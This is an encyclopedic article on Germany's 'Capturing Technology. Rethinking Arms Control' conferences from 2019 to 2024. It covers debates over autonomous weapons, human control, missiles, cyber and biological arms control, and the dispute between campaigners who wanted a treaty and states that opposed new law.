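# "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control": Germany's conferences on military AI

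## The conferences: dates, participants and agenda

"Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" is a series of conferences on new military technology that Germany's Federal Foreign Office began in 2019. The first took place in Berlin on 15 March 2019, and the second on 5 and 6 November 2020, mostly online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Heiko Maas, then foreign minister, hosted both. Their agenda included missiles and cyber attacks, but autonomous weapons got most of the attention. At the first conference, Maas called for international rules to keep lethal weapons under human control, and campaigners who wanted a treaty replied that he was asking for too little. A smaller third conference, on artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, followed in June 2024.

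### Background

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. These agreements often include ways to check compliance, such as inspections or satellite photographs.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons systems* uses nearly the same definition. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), while campaigners call them "killer robots". A drone that finds its own target and dives into it without a human decision is an autonomous weapon, but one that a soldier steers and fires from a distance is not.

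States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Jaura (2019) recounts in *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons* that the member states decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which took over the talks in 2017. The group is open to every member state and decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if one government objects. States that are developing autonomous weapons and states that want to ban them can therefore block each other's proposals. The group's next session was to open on 25 March 2019, ten days after the Berlin conference.

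Older arms control agreements were meanwhile collapsing or nearing expiry. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed their land-based medium-range missiles. Russia had since broken the treaty by developing a new missile of that kind, as Maas (2019) wrote in *Slaying the dragon* a month before the conference, and the United States was withdrawing. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, would expire in 2021. Maas told the conference that the INF Treaty's prospects were bleak. One reason he gave was that neither Moscow nor Washington wanted to be restricted while China, North Korea, India and Pakistan kept adding missiles of the type the treaty banned for Russia and the United States.

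Maas had first announced the conference in Moscow on 18 January 2019, after talks with the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. According to Interfax's *Germany proposes arms control conference involving Russia, U.S., China, others*, he wanted a new arms control architecture that would include "China and others" as well as Russia and the United States.

### Berlin, 15 March 2019

About 450 people came to the foreign ministry. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Forum on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) describes them as government representatives and experts from across the world. The mix was deliberate. Maas (2019), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, told them that a new start in arms control could succeed only if parliamentarians and officials worked alongside think tanks, researchers, soldiers and industry. Two other foreign ministers, Margot Wallström of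 Sweden and Stef Blok of the Netherlands, took part and issued a joint political declaration with Maas. Both represented fellow members of the European Union, so the ministers were a much narrower group than the one Maas had outlined in Moscow.

The organisers asked whether existing agreements still worked. According to the ministry's description, which the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace reproduced after attending, advances in AI, the life sciences and digital technology were producing new kinds of weapons. Some might conflict with international law, and some might not be covered by existing arms control rules. Participants were to consider how to adapt those rules.

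The ministry divided the day into four subjects and gave each to a research institute, which convened the discussion. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, was one of the four and listed the others. The UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu, went through the same four subjects in her speech and said where, if anywhere, the United Nations was dealing with each. Her remarks appeared as Nakamitsu (2019), in *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*. Together the two accounts give the layout of the conference:

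| Subject | Partner institute | Main worry | UN forum in March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), Berlin | Life-and-death decisions without a person who answers for them; faster escalation | The CCW expert group |
| Missiles | Foundation for Strategic Research, Paris | Hypersonic missiles, which shorten the time to react | None |
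| Cyber | International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), London | Attacks on power grids, banks or nuclear facilities whose origin is hard to prove | Two General Assembly groups, one of 25 experts and one open to all states |
| Biotechnology | SIPRI, Stockholm | Genome editing and related methods, which make biological weapons easier to obtain | Expert meetings under the Biological Weapons Convention |

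Nakamitsu was troubled by the gap in arms control for missiles. Her office and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had just made the case for multilateral talks on hypersonic weapons in a joint study, and she hoped the missile panel would discuss it that afternoon.

Nakamitsu also gave reasons for treating four such different subjects together. States handled them separately, she said, and so missed how the technologies combine. She thought they also shared features that set them apart from earlier weapons: they spread easily, even to criminals and terrorists; civilian companies develop much of the technology for civilian ends; and the most important of them, including AI, are general-purpose tools. For her, limiting their military use is therefore less like nuclear arms control than like confronting "the weaponization of electricity". The comparison helps explain the conference's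 call to rethink arms control, since inspectors can count missiles and launchers but have a much harder time with software that also has civilian uses. She wanted states to consider everything from industry self-regulation to legally binding instruments, to look again at Cold War measures such as contacts between armed forces, and to try using new technology for verification.

SIPRI, one of the partner institutes, used the conference to launch *Bio Plus X*, a report by Kolja Brockmann, Sibylle Bauer and Vincent Boulanin, and Bauer then moderated the session on biotechnology. The "X" stands for 3-D printing, AI and robotics, which are converging with biology. *Regulating new military technologies* (Liechtenstein, 2019) reported the argument made in Berlin that laboratory robots could speed up the repeated cycle of designing, building and testing needed to develop a biological weapon. AI could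 help to find changes that make an agent spread more easily or do more harm. The SIPRI researchers judged the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 "ill-equipped to comprehensively address these risks". They proposed modest remedies, mostly outside the treaty. Governments should track scientific developments more systematically and promote awareness of biosecurity among researchers, and companies should tighten their compliance standards.

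SWP also presented a study on the margins of the conference, which dealt with autonomous weapons. Liechtenstein quotes the study's ethical objection, based on human dignity, that robots "do not understand what it means to kill a human being". Participants had a conference reader for background, and ICT4Peace recommended it along with the SIPRI report.

For its report on the conference, Reuters spoke to Kathleen Lawand, who led the Red Cross's work on weapons. She said that "the technology is fast outpacing any norm-setting" and that the weakness of multilateral organisations made regulation difficult. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, includes the article among the press coverage in its *Report on Activities* (2020). Representatives of the campaign, including its coordinator, Mary Wareham, attended the conference.

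Two subjects that got less press coverage, missiles and biological weapons, led to years of further work. Maas used his opening speech to propose an international dialogue on missiles, which the IISS has since run as the Missile Dialogue Initiative. The German government's annual arms control report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, puts German funding for the initiative at 605,000 euros that year. Maas also promised to work for a standing body of scientists to advise the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, and German diplomats were still negotiating for it six years later.

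### Online, 5 and 6 November 2020

By April 2020 the ministry had set 6 November as the date for a second conference. That same month it held the Berlin Forum, a separate online meeting on autonomous weapons alone. Maas addressed the November conference from quarantine at home, after recently meeting a person infected with COVID-19. He said that arms control and the fight against the virus both work only if everybody follows the rules. Maas (2020), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, called the event a "hybrid conference". SIPRI described it as virtual, which it was for those who joined remotely.

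Maas spoke of 1,000 experts from around the world. Graef and Kütt, in *International Conference of the German Federal Foreign Office*, give a figure of more than 1,000, and Project Ploughshares' *Rethinking arms control* gives a total of about 1,000 over the two days. These figures are not quite comparable with the previous year's 450, because attending online takes less commitment than travelling to Berlin.

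On the first day, which was for experts, Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt of the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH ran one of four large workshops. They discussed what new technology could do for arms control. Commercial satellite images let outsiders check whether a state is keeping an agreement. Crowd-sourcing can spread the work of data analysis when an inspectorate has too few staff. Open-source software can build trust, since each side can read the code that the other relies on. SIPRI held a session on the military use of AI. UNIDIR and the ministry organised a panel on trust, whose speakers included Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, an organisation concerned with the use of outer space. According to the foundation's *SWF Participates in Conference & Workshop on Capturing Technology* (2020), the panel looked at how emerging technologies change trust between states and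 how norms of behaviour can help maintain it.

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, published the fullest account by a participant. According to that account, the workshop participants agreed on transparency, trust-building and verification, the traditional principles of arms control. Some experts doubted that governments had the political will to restrain themselves.

On 6 November, ministers from the Czech Republic, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden joined Maas in arguing for a larger European Union role in arms control. Alexey Arbatov, who directs the Center for International Security at a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that politicians may be unable to control the technologies now being developed for war. Project Ploughshares connects his warning to the role of private companies, arguing that as technology passes from military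 laboratories to commercial firms, more buyers can get it cheaply, and these buyers often know less about handling it.

China has tried to turn the same shift to its advantage through "military-civil fusion", a policy that ties the armed forces closely to the domestic technology industry. Elsa Kania, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, pointed out that Beijing had studied the American defence industry and its network of innovators when drawing up the policy.

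Project Ploughshares had the impression of a "chasm", with European countries on one side and Russia, China and, to an extent, the United States on the other. Votes in the American presidential election were still being counted that day, and nobody could say how a new president would affect this divide. Project Ploughshares was writing to urge Canada to spend more on arms control diplomacy, but its description of the divide fits the ministerial line-up. More ministers joined Maas than in 2019, and again they were European.

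The two conferences differed in subject as well as in size. In 2019 the ministry arranged the programme by type of weapon, with one institute for each. The 2020 workshops dealt with AI, trust and verification, which cut across those types. Biotechnology had made up a quarter of the 2019 agenda, but Maas did not mention it in his 2020 speech, which seems odd during a pandemic. Much of the speech was about nuclear diplomacy. New START had less than four months to run, and Maas pressed Washington and Moscow to extend it. He then discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran and North Korea before turning to the European Union's role in regulating new technology.

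### Berlin, 28 June 2024

The third conference took place almost four years later. It lasted one day, opened with speeches by officials, and dealt only with AI and weapons of mass destruction. This subject was chosen because the German Federal Foreign Office saw a gap in the debate. According to its *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024), debate on autonomous weapons and on cybersecurity was well advanced, but debate on what AI might mean for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had barely started.

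Sources differ on attendance. The ministry's page, published on the day of the meeting, gives 190 international experts, and IFSH gives around 190. In a later statement to the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), Germany (2024) reported "up to 160" participants. The higher figure may be the number of registrations. By either count, the meeting was far smaller than its predecessors.

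Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, gave the keynote speech. *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons* (Stickings, 2024) quotes him as saying, "It is clear that artificial intelligence represents a high risk," and reports that he did not expect that anyone could neutralise the risk completely. Günter Sautter, the German government's commissioner for disarmament and arms control, thought that pathogens designed with AI could seriously challenge the ban on biological weapons. He suggested that states might have to adapt their export controls and redraw the line between research freedom and scientists' responsibility.

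Three specialists sat on the panel on chemical weapons: Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory; Gisbert Schneider, who teaches computer-assisted drug design at ETH Zurich; and Stefan Mogl, deputy head of Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. According to Germany's summary, they agreed that AI is not itself a weapon and that its effect depends entirely on the user's intent. They saw governments as the more likely danger, since a state might find a strategic advantage in using AI to develop chemical weapons, while the costs and hazards for non-state groups were still high "at this stage".

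*The fast and the deadly* (2024), a European Leadership Network paper written for the same conference, is more worried than the panel was. It warns that AI could advise people who lack the necessary knowledge on how to make such weapons from scratch. It cites an experiment in which an AI system, running on ordinary hardware, generated 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours, many of them probably more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The paper and the panel can both be right. AI made it faster and easier to find a candidate poison, but anyone who wants to use one must still obtain the ingredients, carry out the synthesis and survive it, and the panel had these hurdles in mind. However, the panel made its judgement in June 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

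Anja Dahlmann, head of IFSH's Berlin office, moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons. She said in her summary that AI can support military decisions and help verify disarmament, but that it also speeds up warfare and leaves people less chance to step in when something goes wrong.

Germany treated the meeting as a first step. Two weeks later it signed an agreement to help pay for an OPCW conference on AI in Morocco that October. China, Qatar, South Korea and Spain also contributed. The Berlin series appears to have ended with its third conference. The government's arms control report for 2025 mentions a workshop on new technologies in Frankfurt and support for UNIDIR's conference on AI and security, but not a fourth "Capturing Technology" conference, and there is no sign of one in 2026.

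## The German government's case: agree on human control first

Germany wanted a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons, but in Geneva it did not press for negotiations on one. It wanted states to agree first, in a non-binding text that even the military powers might accept, that people must keep effective control over every lethal weapon. In his speech at the first conference, Maas explained at length why he wanted limits but said less about why Germany took the steps in this order. The positions of the other states in Geneva explain most of that choice.

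### Why Maas wanted rules early

Maas began with Fritz Haber, the German chemist whose work on ammonia led to mass-produced fertiliser and saved many people from starvation. Haber received the Nobel Prize in 1919. During the First World War, he had helped the German army use chlorine and phosgene as weapons. According to his contemporaries, he hoped that gas would save thousands of lives by ending the war sooner.

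Maas drew several lessons from this. The same research can feed people and kill them, so governments should not try to stifle technology. Doing so would also be fatal for Germany, which exports advanced goods. It is an illusion to hope that a new weapon will contain war. And rules have almost always come too late. States banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died from it, and the ban has still been broken in Syria. He asked whether governments would act with foresight this time.

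Germany and other powers had already agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. But the rule covered only projectiles, and at Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders. The wording of a limit on autonomous weapons may likewise matter as much as its date.

Maas also said it was historically inaccurate to claim that arms control has no place in times of tension. In his account, states turned to arms control because they realised that it could contain their rivalry and protect their common interests better than an uncontrolled arms race. He said it should be "realpolitik in the best sense of the word". This argument appeals to rivals' self-interest, but it still requires them to take part, and including more of them makes an agreement both more valuable and harder to reach. Maas blamed the INF Treaty's troubles partly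 on the countries outside it, and concluded that China and others must share responsibility for stability.

He objected to autonomous weapons on ethical grounds because machines would make life-and-death decisions "on the basis of anonymous datasets". He called this an attack on human dignity and on "the heart of our constitution". The German constitution opens by declaring human dignity inviolable, so the argument carries particular weight with the German government. The objection would apply even if the machines never hit a wrong target, because it concerns who makes the decision.

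The military objections depend on how the machines behave. An enemy might manipulate them, or they might miscalculate. Maas thought that arms races and "flash wars" were virtually inevitable. In a flash war, the two sides' automatic systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any commander can intervene, much as trading programs can crash a stock market within minutes. A general who is unmoved by the argument from dignity might take this one seriously, since no army wants a weapon that can start a war without orders. But Maas gave no evidence that arms races and flash wars were virtually inevitable, and a government may fear having slower weapons than its enemies more than it fears a flash war.

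He concluded that fully autonomous weapons were a red line. Germany wanted to establish the principle of effective human control internationally, which he called a major step towards a global prohibition.

### A declaration before a ban

The governing parties had already endorsed a ban in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018, as Euronews (2019) reported when campaigners rallied in Berlin a few days after the conference. Maas had also called for one in September 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaigners' main dispute with him became whether his diplomacy lived up to these pledges.

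In Geneva, however, France and Germany proposed a political declaration, a joint commitment that would not be legally binding. Euronews reported that they did so because the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, told Liechtenstein that 28 states, including Austria, wanted an immediate ban by treaty, while another group, including the United States, Russia, Israel and Australia, preferred to keep developing the weapons. He placed France and Germany between the two groups.

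Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said in November 2018 that they would not back negotiations on a treaty, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says*. China had called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons while also developing them. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of these governments could block a treaty.

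The argument for starting with a declaration is that the countries investing most in the weapons would not join a ban. States that want one can write a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, but it would not include those countries. A declaration would be easier for them to accept, because it creates no legal duty and needs no parliament to ratify it. Yet a government that signs up to human control has accepted the premise of a ban, because if people must control every lethal weapon, a weapon that nobody controls is ruled out. Diplomats can then settle how much control is enough, and later make the answer legally binding.

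Germany also had a practical reason to stay with the CCW, since moving the talks elsewhere would have meant giving up a process it had done much to build. Its diplomats had co-chaired the first talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, chaired them in the following two years, and negotiated the mandate for the expert group, according to the German Federal Government's annual disarmament report to parliament, *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2020* (2021).

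The first result came in November 2019, when the CCW states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), many of them came from a draft declaration that France and Germany had submitted to the talks in 2018. Maas said the principles had laid a foundation for regulation and brought a worldwide ban much closer, though Germany was still far from its objective. The endorsement supported the German strategy, because states that had refused to negotiate a treaty had accepted at least some common language.

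The history of poison gas also offers a partial precedent. The 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Two later treaties banned possession, and the German Federal Government describes both as successors to the protocol. But the first, on biological weapons, took effect only in 1975. The protocol was also legally binding from the start, which the Franco-German declaration would not have been.

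Germany's case depended heavily on the phrase "human control", which Germany itself had not defined. Two months before the conference, Anja Dahlmann and Marcel Dickow of SWP, the Berlin institute that convened its discussion of autonomous weapons, argued in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) that the government should first define the term if it wanted to live up to its claim of outlawing these weapons. It could do so, for example, in a defence ministry strategy document. *Convergence?* (2019), a survey of government positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, found that all European states accepted that there was a red line and seemed to agree that human control was the central issue, but still had to specify what level and form of control they required.

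A soldier might launch a drone to search an area for an hour and attack any radar it finds there. The soldier chooses the place, the time and the type of target, but the drone selects the particular radar and attacks it without further approval. The drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, but it is much less clear that it operates "entirely beyond human control", the words Maas used for the weapons he wanted to prohibit. If that phrase set the limit, a ban could leave most autonomous weapons legal. If "effective" control meant that a person must approve each target, the ban would be far wider, and the military powers would have much more reason to refuse it. The strategy worked best while nobody had to choose between these readings, but a ban would eventually require a choice.

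### The joint declaration of 15 March 2019

The declaration that Maas issued in Berlin with his Swedish and Dutch colleagues was separate from the Franco-German draft and much more general. In the declaration, which Jaura quotes at length, the ministers said they were deeply worried about global security and the erosion of agreements on nuclear and conventional weapons. Their most specific demand was that Russia return to full and verifiable compliance with the INF Treaty before August, when the American withdrawal would take effect. Russia did not, and the treaty ended that year.

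The ministers wanted governments to closely analyse the possible good and bad effects of new technology and identify where further regulation and new arms control agreements were needed. They also wanted a shared understanding of how technology may change warfare. They called for closer cooperation against the uncontrolled spread of weapons, and for more dialogue with scientists and industry to encourage ethical standards. They said all weapons must be developed and used in full compliance with existing international law.

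None of the passages that Jaura and Liechtenstein quote mentions autonomous weapons, human control or a ban. The call to identify the need for further regulation could cover all three. The sentence on existing law would apply to autonomous weapons as to any others, but a government that sees no need for new rules could also sign it. The three countries pledged to cooperate in strengthening existing arms control agreements on conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction. In the published passages, they did not promise to support a treaty, submit a proposal in Geneva or restrict their own armed forces.

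Maas went much further in his speech than in the joint declaration, naming the weapons he wanted to prohibit and saying he wanted progress in Geneva that same year. He may have had to leave these points out of the declaration to get three governments to agree to it. He described its purpose modestly, as showing the ministers' resolve to put arms control and new technology on the international agenda.

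The German Federal Government later overstated the conference's novelty by reporting that it had achieved this for the first time. By the government's own account, UN expert groups had worked on cyber security since 2004, and the CCW states had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The conference added a meeting at which foreign ministers dealt with these subjects together.

### The proposal to the European Union, 2020

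By the second conference, Germany held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and Maas focused on what the EU could do. He argued that its members had the armed forces, the industry and the regulatory experience to shape standards for the military use of new technology. He and his Czech, Dutch, Finnish and Swedish colleagues proposed a "strategic process" within the EU on responsible military use. The process could examine how EU policies might contribute to security, and the ministers hoped to build a common European understanding of future conflict.

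The German Federal Government reports that the five ministers adopted a joint political declaration proposing the process. The introduction to the same report gives a more ambitious account, in which Maas and his colleagues had already "initiated" the process and its purpose was to develop new arms control instruments. That aim differs from a code for responsible use, which assumes that armed forces will have the technology, whereas arms control may prevent them from having some of it.

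SIPRI made a fuller argument for EU action in *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues, 2020), which the German foreign ministry funded as a contribution to its own initiative. The report warned that the United States and China were shaping how armed forces everywhere thought about AI. It pointed to the imbalance in research and development spending among the world's leading software and computer service companies. In 2018, those in the United States spent 77.4 billion dollars, those in China 11.8 billion and those in the EU 10.1 billion.

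They saw a danger to Germany's strategy. If Washington and Beijing grew more anxious about each other's abilities and abandoned restraint, the EU might come under pressure to reconsider its demand for human control. The talks in Geneva had also shown that a few EU members with good proposals might not be enough to influence either power. A united EU would carry more weight. EU members also had military and economic reasons to work together, because their forces need compatible equipment and none of them can easily afford to develop the next generation of weapons alone.

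Boulanin and colleagues suggested that the EU start from the ethical guidelines on civilian AI that an expert group had written for the European Commission. A new group of national experts could work out how far these applied to armed forces. Existing EU committees could host other discussions on legal reviews of new weapons and technical standards for safety. The researchers expected the process to be difficult because the EU has limited powers over armaments and its members saw the risks and opportunities differently.

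The EU appears never to have set up a process under the name the ministers gave it. In April 2021 the ministry reported that Germany had contributed to the Strategic Compass, an EU security and defence policy plan then in preparation, but the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Heiko Maas on the adoption of the Annual Disarmament Report* (2021) does not mention a separate process. The EU did take up the subject. In February 2025 its representatives delivered the European Union's *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025) to a security forum in Vienna, calling for attention to both the opportunities and the risks. By then the phrase was common in diplomacy, so its use is weak evidence that the five ministers had any influence.

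The war in Ukraine had meanwhile changed the military side of the discussion. According to a paper from the European Union Military Staff (2025), the EU's Military Committee believed that AI had become "a strategic asset" and that the EU must adapt its strategic posture. The committee was concerned about misuse, including disinformation and cyber threats, but valued the speed, precision and reach that AI gives armed forces. The ministers had hoped in 2020 that Europe would lead by example, but five years later its military advisers were at least as concerned with keeping up.

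### Missiles, cyber attacks and biological weapons

Maas had made a proposal in 2019 for each of the conference's other three subjects. The one on missiles produced results soonest. He wanted a dialogue partly because missiles were spreading, even to armed groups in the Middle East. The only multilateral arrangement was the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which 143 states had promised to announce launches in advance and report each year on their missile programmes. The code is not legally binding and does not limit how many missiles a state may have.

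The Missile Dialogue Initiative held its first conference in Berlin in October 2019, seven months after the speech. According to the German Federal Government, it also met alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2020 and held a second conference online that September, with a focus on Asia. Experts and officials discussed topics including New START and the future of nuclear arms control. The initiative still exists as a forum for discussion. It was meant to help states prepare for agreements on missiles, but they have not yet negotiated one as a result.

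On cyber attacks, Maas proposed starting where states' interests plainly overlap. He said no country can want hackers to paralyse world trade, manipulate payments or endanger aviation. From there, states could work towards universal norms of behaviour. He saw no need for a new forum, since the UN and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) already had suitable ones, but he said political will had been missing.

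In his second speech, Maas counted the EU's new sanctions regime against cyber attackers among the achievements since the first conference. The EU created the regime in May 2019 and first used it in July 2020. The sanctions consist of travel bans and asset freezes, and the early targets came from Russia, China and North Korea. In Berlin, Maas had asked for rules that all states would share, but sanctions are a penalty that one group of states imposes on others. The regime also grew out of EU work on cyber diplomacy that dated back to at least 2015, so the conference deserves little credit for it.

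Progress on shared rules was slower. The German government reported that 52 states were gradually carrying out 16 OSCE measures to build trust, such as better communication between governments, but the OSCE had agreed on these before the conference. At the UN, the cyber security group open to all states agreed on its final report in March 2021, and the smaller group of experts finished that May. The General Assembly had already decided on a five-year successor to the open group, and a coalition including every EU member proposed a separate programme of action. Germany took part in all this and argued that international law applies online, but the UN discussions would have gone ahead without the Berlin conference.

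The proposal on biology, a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, was the most concrete of the three and has taken the longest. The convention had 183 members but no organisation to check compliance, only a support unit of three people. Negotiations on a verification system had failed in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty already had a scientific advisory body that could serve as a model.

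By early 2021 Germany was drafting a plan, and UNIDIR was comparing possible designs for it in a joint project. The government hoped to present a version with majority support at the convention's next review conference, but the pandemic delayed preparations. Negotiations were still going on in 2025.

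## The objections: too little for campaigners, too much for some states

Frank Sauer told Liechtenstein that in the 2019 Geneva talks, France and Germany stood between 28 states that wanted an immediate ban and a group that opposed one. Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that Austria, Brazil and Chile had formally proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Supporters of a ban were a minority of the more than 80 states taking part, and under the consensus rule even a majority would not have been enough. Support for binding rules has grown since. At the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, which is a looser demand than a ban.

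### Why campaigners wanted a treaty

The day before the first Berlin conference, Human Rights Watch called on Germany to join like-minded countries in opening treaty negotiations. Mary Wareham, advocacy director of its arms division, also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the two organisations took similar positions. They cited Maas's September 2018 appeal to the UN General Assembly to ban fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late", and objected that Germany was proposing only a declaration. The conference did not satisfy Wareham, who wrote for the campaign that Maas had called for new rules but had not explicitly proposed treaty talks.

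The obvious objection was that a treaty would achieve little without the military powers. Human Rights Watch responded by pointing to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Talks under the CCW had failed to end the suffering from either weapon, so governments negotiated the bans outside it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but Wareham called the treaties "enormously effective". Germany had helped negotiate both and signed them, so it could hardly argue that a ban is worthless without the largest armies. The precedent looks weaker now than in 2019. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it.

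Wareham gave nine reasons for a treaty in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019), which she delivered in Geneva twelve days after the conference. She argued that a ban would stigmatize the weapons, so even governments that did not join would be inclined to respect it. She also argued that a simple prohibition is easier to enforce than rules that someone must interpret case by case. She thought little of the existing safeguard, the legal review that states are supposed to carry out before they adopt a new weapon, because only about 30 states did so, to varying standards, and none published the results. A treaty could also lead states to criminalize violations, so that someone would answer for unlawful killings.

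She told the diplomats that the campaign could not support political declarations, guidelines or codes of conduct in place of new law. If the CCW did not agree in 2019 to negotiate, it would be "time to look elsewhere". Two days later, in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), she complained that a small group of states had again limited the ambition of the majority.

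The campaign had come to Geneva straight from Berlin, where nearly 100 of its members met on 22 and 23 March. It was their first international gathering since 2014, and they chose the city partly because they hoped Germany would take the lead. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her work against landmines, told reporters in Berlin, "You cannot lead from the rear." The roboticist Noel Sharkey predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany backed a treaty. His prediction was optimistic, since France was proposing the same declaration as Germany.

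Some of the German support for a treaty came from groups with no history of peace activism. According to the campaign, the industry association BDI, whose members include the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, had published a five-page paper urging the government to work for a treaty. The German Informatics Society, which has 20,000 members, had called in February for more ambition. Rheinmetall's chief executive told shareholders that May that the company did not develop, make or sell autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. A company with no such product gives up little by supporting a ban, but the BDI's position made it harder for the government to cite German industry's interests as a reason to oppose one. In July 2019 Katja Keul, a Green member of parliament, led a successful effort to have the OSCE's parliamentary assembly urge its 57 member states to support negotiations on a ban.

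Campaigners also cited public opinion. In an Ipsos survey of 26 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. *Time to get serious before it's too late* (Wareham 2019) gives the figure two years earlier as 56 percent. In Germany 72 percent were opposed, 14 percent were in favour and 14 percent were unsure. Of the German opponents, 77 percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 60 percent worried about technical failures. These answers are close to Maas's own objections, but they do not show whether Germans would have preferred a treaty to a declaration.

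### What the treaty would contain

In April 2020 Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, presented the campaign's proposal at Germany's online Berlin Forum. She had set it out in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The treaty would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensor data, but it would not ban them all. It would have three main parts:

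1. A general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war.
2. A ban on developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature escape such control. An example is a system so complex that its users cannot understand it or predict its effects. The ban could also cover all weapons that select people as targets, however well someone controls them.
3. Duties to ensure that people keep meaningful control over all the other weapons within the treaty's scope.

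Docherty divided control into elements that negotiators could write rules about. The operator should understand the surroundings and the system, including what it might identify as a target, and have time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, pass on relevant information and let a person intervene after activation. Limits on where it operates, for how long and against which targets would also help. She considered none of these sufficient alone and left negotiators to decide which to make compulsory.

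Under these rules, a soldier could probably still send the drone to search an area for an hour and attack any radar there, provided the soldier knew what it might mistake for a radar. The drone would probably be banned if its software could change its own targeting criteria without permission. A drone that targeted people could be illegal even if it met both conditions. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty* (2020) describes the restrictions as narrow and aimed at future weapons, although states would also have to examine existing ones.

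This is closer to the German position than the public quarrel suggests. Michael Biontino, an adviser to the German foreign ministry, told a seminar in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020 that Germany wanted the world to renounce weapons without human control, but did not want a general ban on highly autonomous systems. FUNAG, a foundation attached to the Brazilian foreign ministry, published the seminar papers. The campaign and Germany did disagree about the targeting of people and about wording. Docherty preferred "meaningful" control to Germany's "effective" control, which she thought depended too much on outcomes. A weapon that reliably hits the right target might count as effectively controlled even if nobody understands how it selects targets.

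Biontino and Wareham also disagreed about whether a declaration or a treaty should come first. Biontino pointed out that a declaration needs only a general description of autonomous weapons, whereas a comprehensive prohibition needs a clear-cut definition, which states did not have. That is a good argument for starting with a declaration. Wareham had argued that negotiating a treaty would help states agree on a definition. Even the governments that wanted a treaty were divided on intermediate steps. At the Berlin Forum, Chile's Pamela Moraga called political declarations insufficient, while Brazil's Alessandro Candeas wanted a binding protocol but accepted that declarations might help on the way.

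In *Digital Diplomacy Keeps Pressure on Killer Robots Challenge* (2020), Human Rights Watch welcomed the forum as groundwork for a treaty. It agreed with Maas that the weapons were a red line, and called a treaty the "only logical way" to hold that line.

### The case against new law

American and British officials spoke at the same meeting. The detailed account of their remarks comes from opponents, Geyer and Acheson (2020), who wrote *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum* for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a member of the campaign. Their summary of the American view is consistent with the paper that Karl Chang, a Pentagon lawyer, had written for the Rio seminar.

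Amanda Wall of the US State Department argued that a new technology does not by itself create a gap in the law. The laws of war already require attackers to tell civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Lieutenant Colonel David Walker of the British defence ministry agreed that states should not create new law, but accepted that autonomous weapons pose unique challenges and that their developers would have to keep reassessing how they review these weapons. Chang said the Pentagon opposed any new standard on human control.

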